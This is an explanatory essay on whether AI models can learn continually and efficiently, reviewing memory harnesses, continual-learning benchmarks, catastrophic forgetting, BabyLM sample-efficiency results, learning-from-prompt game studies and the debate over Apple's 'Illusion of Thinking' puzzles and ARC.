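The third row is good evidence of a latent ability, because the model had the same weights as in the first row and its only help was a record of what it had done on other tasks. For instance, it stopped looking up how the apps worked because that information was already in the record of its earlier attempts.

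As it learned, the agent also became more likely to submit answers on the database tasks without running any exploratory queries, and it submitted more wrong answers than the agent without memory. Adding reinforcement learning brought the queries back in the later tasks, presumably because careless attempts earned less reward. However, the overall difference between the last two rows is only 2.2 points, which is too small to be sure of.

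Learning was much easier under these conditions than under Patel's. Each task closely resembled the earlier ones, and the agent had many tries at each, with feedback from an automatic grader. A podcast editor doesn't have each clip graded 16 times before moving on to the next.

### Notes and retrieval

Keeping every attempt becomes expensive, so most products save less. The agent may write notes, or the harness may store facts and retrieve those that seem relevant to the new task. Both methods depend on predicting what will matter later, and the prediction can be wrong.

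To measure how much these methods help, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. Their measure is

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Measuring gain this way prevents a strong model from looking like a good learner just because it did well from the start.

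In one of the six domains, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the table names and column formats change, so the agent also has to discard outdated knowledge.

| What the system kept | GPT-5.4, gain (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, gain (%) |
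|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20.1 | 25.4 |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | 20.2 | not reported |
| Long conversation, compressed as it grew (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6 | 23.9 |
| Its own notes | 7.8 | 18.2 |
| A playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | 8.6 | not reported |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats systems designed to manage memory. It did beat the notes and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide. The best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed they were wrong, and saved memories could make this worse by preserving the mistake.

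A correct lesson can also do harm when it is applied to the wrong kind of task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested an agent that stored useful instructions as it repaired code. With a single memory shared across all kinds of task, the agent did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only instructions from the same family of tasks, it beat the agent with the shared memory by 0.063 and the one without updates by 0.055, on average over 27 sequences of tasks. Those gains are small, and they depend on the harness recognising which family a new task belongs to, whereas an employee's new assignments don't always come labelled that way.

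### Retraining on what users do

A company can also collect records of how people use a model and train the next version on them. This works best for lessons that apply to many users, such as how to operate a popular program. It works less well for one customer's preferences, because training them into the shared weights would impose them on everybody else. A separate copy for each customer avoids that, but the customer may have to start again when the developer releases a better model.

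More frequent training would at least shorten the wait. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, said in his reply to Patel that in the forecast, laboratories add a fine-tuning run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, mainly because he expected AI systems that write code to speed up the research. Patel sees a large advantage in the fact that one model could learn from all its copies working in different jobs. In December he added that the returns would probably diminish, because the millionth AI consultant will have seen far less that is new than the thousandth.

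### Changing the weights, and forgetting

One problem with frequent training is that a neural network trained on one task after another can lose what it learned first. Researchers found this in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, according to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). It is now better known as catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights, a and b, can show how training on a new task makes a network fail an old one. Suppose the old task requires a + b = 2, and both weights are 1. The new task requires a = 3. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, so a + b is now 4 and the network fails the old task. It could do both tasks with b = −1, but the new examples don't push b in that direction. Mixing in some old examples would, which is why this method, called rehearsal or replay, is a standard remedy.

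Rehearsal requires the developer to keep something from every earlier task. The researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* (2022) said it was unclear what the network should store. He also thought the biggest open questions about continual learning went beyond forgetting, so eliminating it wouldn't be enough.

Recent experiments show that models still forget much of what they learn in sequence. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. When it learned the facts in sequence, it recalled only about a fifth as many, or about half as many with rehearsal. In a cycle of six tasks with rehearsal, the model kept at least 84.9% of what it had first learned on each task. Rehearsal protected the abilities the model started with less well. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense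 sentence completion, fell by 13.7 points, and the first task alone caused more than half of that loss.

Storing a fact in the weights doesn't guarantee that the model can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts, one after another. The models recited newly stored facts more easily than they used them. Varied training examples helped the models answer new questions about a fact more than strict repetition did.

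Forgetting can also affect methods that change only the prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, which went through tool use, finance questions and biology questions in turn. A method that rewrites the prompt and keeps the weights fixed raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain was gone after the biology stage. Only one method finished at or above the model's starting level on all three subjects. It trained the weights on the new material while keeping the model's answers close to those of its previous version.

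The researchers also tried to update the model with facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and methods that held on to old behaviour struggled to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning did this best, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward. A model has to replace outdated facts while preserving most of what it knows, and so far no single method does both well.

### The argument from imitation

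*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a post from March 2026, argues that enormous context windows would not be enough for continual learning, even if models got much better at using them. It begins with a program that learns the video game Breakout by playing it, starting from random weights and changing them over a million steps. It then considers a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that is trained to predict the program's moves at every stage and then has its weights frozen.

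The transformer might imitate the program well at a particular stage. But to keep improving as the program does, it would have to reproduce the effects of a vast number of weight changes using only its activations. The post's author thinks this is hopeless in practice, because the only feasible way to find out what a million learning steps produce is to run them. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on human writing could imitate someone as they are today, or after a month of studying a new subject, but not their growth over a twenty-year career.

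To illustrate the claim, the author imagines removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. The author predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks. The concepts build on one another, so understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to understand all of this before it writes each token. On this view, writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to understand them within the same number of layers. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can understand more of the same page.

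One commenter replied that notes can do more than this. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write down the conclusion so that later passes don't have to derive it again. The network also stores its internal representation of the earlier text, which the commenter argued could serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that it can itself absorb quickly. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, but doubted that automating AI research would require learning a field as new as linear algebra would be to that model.

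According to the post, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so both sides rely on intuition about what a transformer can do. The results from Mirtaheri and colleagues don't settle the question either, because learning the layout of a code repository requires new information but hardly any new concepts.

The post's conclusion is also narrower than its title may suggest, because it covers only models that learn by imitation and then have their weights frozen. It leaves open whether a language model could become a continual learner if developers added a procedure that kept changing the weights, and it doesn't claim that language models can't reach superintelligence. If the argument is right, continual learning in this strong sense is a missing capability that no harness can supply, though a new training method might.

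### What companies had released by December 2026

Patel's prediction that laboratories would release something called continual learning in 2026 came true in a limited way. Anthropic marketed its memory files and dreaming as a form of learning. Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex also had set procedures for keeping memories and skills that let the agent choose what to save. In all of these, the learning happens outside the model's weights. Google's sleep framework does change the weights, but it remained a research project. The start-up Engram aims to train a team's knowledge into a model, which its founders say in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* would give it the company knowledge of someone who has worked there for years.

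Independent evidence about the coding agents includes Continual Learning Bench, where Claude Code achieved a gain of 23.9% and Codex 14.6%. *Continual Learning Exam* tested newer models on 120 tasks from professions such as finance, law and engineering. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and the agent must pass each level to reach the next. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness may keep memories and skills throughout. The best of the 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even though it received feedback and a second submission whenever it failed.

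It's hard to tell how much of this was learning. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass about 46% of the levels, which is close to the actual result. If the later levels are harder, the agent may have needed to learn just to keep its success rate steady. The second submission raised the number of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 systems, but correcting work after feedback doesn't require the agent to remember anything for the next task. A run with the memory erased between levels would show much more clearly how much experience had helped.

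The studies of forgetting and weight updates used models much smaller than commercial ones, so they show which methods are promising but can't establish how well a frontier model would learn if its developer kept training it during use.

### What a learning curve would have to show

If today's models have a latent ability to learn continually, their performance should rise with experience while their weights stay fixed. Scores could also rise because the later tasks are easier, so the evaluator should compare the agent at every point with an otherwise identical agent that has no memory, and repeat the test with the tasks in a different order. Mirtaheri and colleagues did both, and their agent passed this part of the test.

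The improvement should also carry over to tasks that the agent hasn't practised. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this as forward transfer:

forward transfer = average of (score on a task just before learning it − the original model's score on that task)

Suppose an agent solves 30% of problems in an average code repository it hasn't worked in before, and 50% in one repository after working there for a month. The evaluator then moves it to an equally difficult repository and lets it keep its memory. If its score drops back to 30%, what it learned was specific to the first repository. If it starts at 40%, half of the gain has carried over, probably because it picked up better working habits. An experienced programmer who changed jobs would still be able to use much of what they had learned.

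There is less evidence for this kind of carry-over. Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first problem after each change of conditions, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes retained more useful knowledge across these changes than any other system tested, though it adapted less well afterwards. GPT-5.4 with its full history retained almost none, so nearly all of its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Frozen models can evidently improve with practice in a familiar setting, and a better harness may be all they need for that. It is still unknown whether they can build up expertise over months, partly because the sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain only tens of problems.

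The linear algebra experiment would be a much harder test. An evaluator could give the model exercises and feedback as well as the textbooks, let it take notes for as long as a student would study, and then set problems that none of the books cover. If the model's score kept rising with its weights frozen, that would be strong evidence against the argument from imitation. If it failed, the evaluator could repeat the experiment with an identical model that can update its weights. If that model succeeded, it would suggest that frozen weights had been the obstacle.

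## Sample efficiency

Sample efficiency measures how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people seem to be far ahead of AI models. An agent that keeps learning on the job would still be of little use if it needed a thousand examples of every lesson, because a particular kind of mistake may come up only once or twice a year.

Discussions of sample efficiency often conflate three quantities: the data a model needs for pretraining, for fine-tuning, and for learning from examples in a prompt. Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort claims by the company's own rules. The developer had to pretrain the model on trillions of words before it could read a claim. The insurer might then need a few hundred sorted claims to fine-tune it, or might put five examples in the prompt without changing the weights. A model can be very inefficient in pretraining and still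 learn quickly from a prompt, so the complaint that models need far more data than people do can be true of one quantity and false of another.

### Words heard and words read

Children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite studies indicating that children process grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The version of Llama 3 in Patel's calculation trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, which makes roughly 11 trillion words:

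11 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000

Llama 3's training set is about 220,000 times as large as the five-year-old's 50 million words. Warstadt and colleagues put the usual gap at only three or four orders of magnitude, which fits models with smaller training sets.

These ratios compare learners who are taught different things in different ways. A child also sees and touches things, and parents point at what they are talking about. The model learns chemistry, contract law and several programming languages, which no five-year-old knows. The ratios are therefore a fair measure of how much text developers use, but they don't reliably show how much text a model would need in order to learn what a child learns.

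### Sutskever, Chollet and the head start

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes models make. He also compared a competitive programming student who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

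In 2019, François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it got and how unfamiliar the tasks were. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. ARC-AGI-3 applies the same principle by lowering players' scores when they use more actions than a person.

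Applying Chollet's definition to a language model requires deciding whether the trillions of words in its pretraining data count as experience or as prior knowledge, like the schooling an adult brings to a new job. If they count as experience, the model learns extremely slowly. If they count as prior knowledge, only its experience with the new task matters, and it may learn quite fast. Much of the disagreement about sample efficiency is about this choice.

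One defence of the models is that people had a head start too, because evolution prepared their brains over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks that he himself could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. He rejects it for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people "might just have better machine learning, period".

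Sutskever's argument works well against the idea that evolution supplied the knowledge itself, since the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to store a library. But evolution may well have supplied the better learning method. That head start would explain why people learn faster, but it would not show that models learn equally well. The argument is also weaker for language, which Sutskever mentions alongside mathematics and programming. People have been speaking for much longer than they have been writing code, and Chomsky argued that children are born with constraints on the grammars they consider.

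Another defence is that a developer pays for pretraining once and every copy of the model shares the result. If 100 million people use a model trained on 11 trillion words, that is 110,000 words per user, about the length of a long novel. Every person, by contrast, has to learn to read from the beginning. This is a good reply to the objection that inefficient pretraining makes models uneconomic. It doesn't help with subjects on which little text exists, such as a new branch of science or the habits of one company, where models have to learn from few examples or not at all.

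### Which kind of efficiency could be latent

Suppose two developers arrive at exactly the same weights, one after training on a trillion words and the other after ten trillion. The finished models would behave identically in every test, although one procedure was ten times as efficient. Efficiency in pretraining is therefore a property of the training procedure, and no prompt, harness or steering direction could draw it out of the finished model's weights. A developer can improve it only by training another model with a better procedure, so this limitation is removable only in the sense that somebody may invent such a procedure.

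Learning from examples in the prompt is different, because the weights stay fixed and determine how well the model uses the examples. As with any other skill, a model may have this ability without showing it, and evaluators can look for it by giving the model a better harness or more time to reason.

The number of examples fine-tuning needs depends on both the procedure and the starting weights. If a few examples are enough, the model may learn fast, or it may have had little left to learn, as with the password-locked models.

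### Training on a child's ration of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, directly tests the sample efficiency of pretraining by having entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. A standard test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs and checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair.

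GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people agree with the answer key about 90% of the time, and a group's combined judgment agrees 96% of the time. So a model can learn most ordinary grammar from roughly the number of words a child hears. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries performed comparably on BLiMP to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Most of what commercial models gain from their vast training sets must therefore be something other than basic grammar.

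The small models do much worse on the constructions that linguists use to argue for innate knowledge. To turn "The boy who is laughing can sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary would get "Is the boy who laughing can sleep?" GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words barely beat chance at forming questions, and adding data within that range didn't help. In another experiment that Bazin and colleagues discuss, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children failed to follow the main-clause rule.

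They take these failures as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. Replacing Wikipedia with child-directed speech, the main thing young children hear, made no consistent difference to the models either. Still, they point out that although current models haven't shown that grammar can be learned without innate rules, this doesn't prove that such rules are necessary. The comparison favors the models in one respect, because most of them went through their data three to ten times, while a child hears each conversation once.

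A better training procedure can greatly reduce the data a model needs. Charpentier and colleagues trained two designs, GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, for ten passes over the competition's text. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word, while GPT-BERT also learned to fill in missing words and had a more modern architecture. The table gives average scores over the language tasks, using the best GPT-BERT variant in each track.

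| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry in 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million, so the improved design helped more than a tenfold increase in data. GPT-BERT had won the previous year, and no new entry beat it in the larger track, while the new winner in the smaller track was ahead by one point. The most popular idea among entrants, arranging the text from easy to hard, has not consistently helped. In September 2026, GPT-BERT still had the best BLiMP score of any model in the review by Bazin and colleagues.

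The gap in pretraining is therefore real, and public research has made little recent progress in closing it. The entrants are mostly small academic teams, so a large laboratory may have better methods. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about how people learn so efficiently, but that circumstances made them hard to discuss.

BabyLM also shows how the three kinds of efficiency depend on one another. The organisers had hoped to test the models by prompting them, but found that robust in-context learning doesn't emerge from so little data. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism it requires appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or about 19 to 38 times a child's 100 million words. The organisers had to fine-tune the models instead, on up to 10,000 examples per task, and every model still fell short of people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding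 tasks. A model that has read trillions of words may need only a short instruction for the same tasks. Developers have in effect accepted very slow learning in pretraining in exchange for quick learning from prompts.

### Practice with rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own efficiency problem. As Sutskever pointed out to Patel, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single grade. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information. The longest run by Yue and colleagues had about 460,000 answers, so its grades carried at most 58 kilobytes, about as much as 10,000 words of plain text. A person who fails at a problem can often see which step went wrong, and may need only one or two more attempts.

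Sutskever thinks a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends, could help. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. But he expects a value function only to speed up training, because a model could eventually learn the same things without it. He doesn't think it would fix poor generalisation.

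It is harder to establish how far the results of such training carry over. Sutskever's evidence is mostly anecdotal. He describes a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second, although similar models do very well on hard programming tests. He suspects that laboratories choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks, which would raise scores faster than general ability. Patel distinguishes between adding training tasks until they cover every skill a laboratory wants and finding a method by which practice at one skill improves others.

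The experimental results are mixed. In the algebra experiment by Wang and colleagues, practice carried over to new combinations of the same parts. Carrying over to a different kind of work is a much harder test. In METR's November tests, the models designed new evaluations poorly, which fits Sutskever's view, but designing evaluations may simply be difficult.

To measure this gap properly, researchers would have to give people and models the same number of marked attempts at the same unfamiliar skill, then test both on related work. Sutskever is probably right that people would need fewer attempts, but his claim that they generalise dramatically better is an informed judgment rather than a measurement. Developers can keep adding training tasks, so models may become more capable without becoming more efficient learners.

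### Learning from the prompt

A learner can learn a lot from very few examples if it already has the right ideas. Suppose someone sees the number 8, drawn at random from a hidden group that they know is either the six powers of two from 2 to 64 or the fifty even numbers up to 100. The chance of drawing 8 is 1/6 from the first group and 1/50 from the second, so a single example favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. After four examples, all powers of two, the odds are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A learner who had never thought of powers of two would not have this advantage.

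Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used this number game to compare people with OpenAI's o1-mini. Given only the number 15, people tended to accept nearby numbers and other multiples of five as members of the group, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. o1-mini needed four examples before its answers matched those of a statistical model of the game as closely as people's did. That statistical model was already known to predict human answers well, so the experiment partly measures whether o1-mini guesses as people do. Accepting only 15 is cautious, but not necessarily wrong. The researchers also encouraged direct yes-or-no answers, and o1-mini is now an old model.

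Newer models do much better at games in which they can experiment. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The players had to work out the rules of simple video games that showed colours instead of recognisable objects. On the levels they won, most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win for the first time. Two reinforcement-learning programs without pretraining needed orders of magnitude more experience. Pretraining, however wasteful, evidently helped the language models learn new games quickly.

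The models still didn't quite match people. With general hints about such games in its prompt, the best model solved 65% of levels by the study's main count, against 75% for people. People also made better use of what they had learned. After their first win on a level, they needed a median of 32 steps to win again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their own reasoning had described a shorter one. In those cases the model didn't use information it already had, which looks more like a latent ability than a missing one. Repeating the route was less common in larger Qwen models and almost absent in DeepSeek's models.

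The most recent comparison, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger models and stranger rules. It introduces 20 text games, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players got five or ten attempts at each game. The models' weights were fixed, so they could learn only from records of earlier attempts. The learning gain below is the average score on the last two or three attempts minus the average on the first two or three, and the slope is the average improvement per attempt.

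| Player | Peak score | Average score | Learning gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reached higher peaks than any model, but this comparison favours people because it sets the highest peak scores among 21 to 30 students per game against each model's average over its trials. Opus 5.5 beat the average of the top five students on all four measures, so it very probably learned these games better than a typical student would. People were clearly better at varying their strategies and recovering from bad attempts. After a bad attempt, they set a personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared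 with 22% for the models.

Some of this learning ability was latent. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak score rose from 57.0 in a general-purpose harness to 74.3 in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its own models, and its learning gain rose from 14.5 to 22.2. Neither harness contained the games' rules. An evaluator who had tried only the general-purpose harness would have concluded that Sol learned far more slowly than people.

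Models may still be harder to teach by explanation than to train by example. Patel distinguished the amount of data a learner needs from how easily someone can explain a task to it, as a senior researcher does with a student. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) measured something close to the latter in models that answered without reasoning first. It found that one description was worth 35 to 38 demonstrations to an idealised reference learner, but no more than 8.1 to any of the models. Reasoning might narrow that difference.

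The gap between models and people in learning from a prompt has nearly closed for short games with clear scores, but a model's score during practice can overstate what it has learned. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people and models chose which goals to practise. GPT-5 did better than people while learning, but its performance dropped significantly when it was tested, whereas people rehearsed their solutions and held fairly steady.

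## Judging a limitation before it is overcome

Several limitations that looked serious in 2024 have since shrunk or disappeared, and both optimists and sceptics like to cite this record. Optimists can call any limitation that has been fixed a removable handicap, and sceptics can call any that remains a missing capability. Neither claim can be wrong, because the labels depend only on whether a fix exists yet. They therefore don't help a forecaster predict which of today's limitations will go quickly.

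### What each side should state in advance

Anyone who calls a limitation a removable handicap should name the intervention that will remove it, the budget, the expected gain and the date. A sceptic should state the largest gain that the same intervention could produce with the same budget and by the same date. Both predictions should be about the same model.

When Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about podcast work, Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 but named no method, so a success in 2031 wouldn't show whether the models of 2025 already had the ability. Greenblatt named a method, fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning, but no budget, target or deadline.

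They could have turned this into a fair test. Suppose Patel would publish 30% of the clips that a particular model picks. Greenblatt might predict that fine-tuning it on 300 of Patel's past choices, for under $5,000, will raise the figure to at least 60% by the end of the year, and Patel might predict that it will stay below 40%. The result would then support one of them, or show that both were wrong if it fell in between. The limit on examples matters because 300 can mostly only draw out a skill the model already has, while a million could teach it the skill.

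A sceptic who calls a limitation "fundamental" makes a much stronger claim, because it covers interventions nobody has tried. Apple researchers came close to making it in 2025.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's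 own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

The Apple group compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, let Claude and the DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to about zero on large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped, even though the models then only had to carry it out.

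Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, went further and called the chance that models like Claude or o3 would reach AGI "truly remote", but it acknowledged that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

### Impossible puzzles and long answers

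The most damaging objection, raised by Lawsen (2025) in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so the models had received zero for failing to solve puzzles with no solution. Lawsen also noted that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checker accepted any valid one, which is much easier to find.

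Lawsen's other main objection was that the Hanoi answers were too long. At about ten tokens a move, the solution takes 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, which is over the limit. However, most models failed before nine disks, which needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models had cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

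The Apple group then dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but stood by their conclusion. They replied that the models' first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 with ten. This is a good answer to Lawsen, because abbreviating a long solution would not explain an illegal move near the beginning.

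Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so this shows that the models knew the procedure, but not that they could carry it out, because a computer would make the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had excluded tools for that reason. Readers will side with Lawsen if they want the puzzle solved, but with Apple if they want to know whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself.

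The Apple group was surprised that supplying the procedure didn't help the models. Sean Goedecke wrote on his blog that this surprise puzzled him, since the models had seen the procedure many times in training. The group answered that supplying the procedure didn't help with Checker Jumping either, a puzzle that is probably less familiar to the models. Both points imply that the models had a plan but failed to carry it out.

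### Whether a sudden drop means a missing ability

An abrupt fall in accuracy can result from small errors as well as from a barrier. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will solve the puzzle in 73% of attempts with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine, because each added disk requires more moves, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

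Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, overlooked this when they tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They assumed that a model which truly reasons would get worse gradually, so they took the sharp drops they found as a sign that the models relied on brittle rules of thumb. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi compounds errors in the same way, so accuracy should drop sharply in either case. Their results do suggest that the pattern persisted in newer models.

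Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out unlucky token choices by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. It still failed, and at eight disks it did worse than the 18.2% it scored with random sampling, so unlucky choices were not the main cause. But a model can compute the wrong move without any randomness, so accumulated errors could still explain the failures.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked out such an explanation in detail. They suppose that small inaccuracies in the model's attention, the mechanism by which it picks out relevant earlier tokens, build up over the length of a task. The model makes a mistake when the combined error crosses a threshold. If the error can point in two independent directions, their formula simplifies to

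accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task and r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. With r at 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. It usually fitted well, and better than assuming independent errors at every step, though it failed completely in one case. They also found prompts that lowered the error rate, so at least some of the unreliability was removable without training.

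### What a rerun changed

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test whether long answers caused the failures in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole explanation.

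They also tried a more promising fix, having two copies of the model take turns and discuss the puzzle. Earlier studies had reported that cooperating agents explore more solutions and stay coherent for longer. The pair did worse than the single model and began to struggle with only four disks, which need 15 moves. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. The test used ten attempts per puzzle size and one way of organising the dialogue, so it doesn't settle whether teams of agents help in general.

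The results for River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini solved them with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes close to 200 crossings, but the solution just repeats the same step, in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. Gemini also had little trouble with the puzzles for a boat of two, which are solvable only with three pairs or fewer. Shojaee and colleagues had continued to cite failures with three pairs, an 11-move problem, after they withdrew the impossible cases. Those failures were therefore specific to particular models rather than common to all reasoning models.

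The narrow claim about the Tower of Hanoi, that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, has held up fairly well. Neither giving them the procedure nor shortening the answers fixed this. The evidence never supported the broader claim that they faced a fundamental barrier to reasoning. Testing that claim would have required a prediction, such as that no model trained by current methods would solve ten disks without tools by the end of 2026.

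### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet thought language models lacked the ability to work out a new rule from a few examples, and he built ARC-AGI-1, the original set of ARC puzzles, to test for it. In one puzzle, the solver has to notice that each shape needs one more cell to become a square. He doubted that simply training larger base models would supply this ability.

According to the forum post *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), the first model to reach the 85% target was a preview version of OpenAI's o3, in December 2024. ARC Prize reported at the time that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The extra 12 points came from more computation with the same model, so they count as elicitation. Most of the improvement over earlier models came from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had also included public ARC puzzles in the training data.

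Chollet's claim that base models were missing something has held up, since their scores on these puzzles stayed poor through years of further scaling. But anyone who expected the missing ability to take many years to build was wrong.

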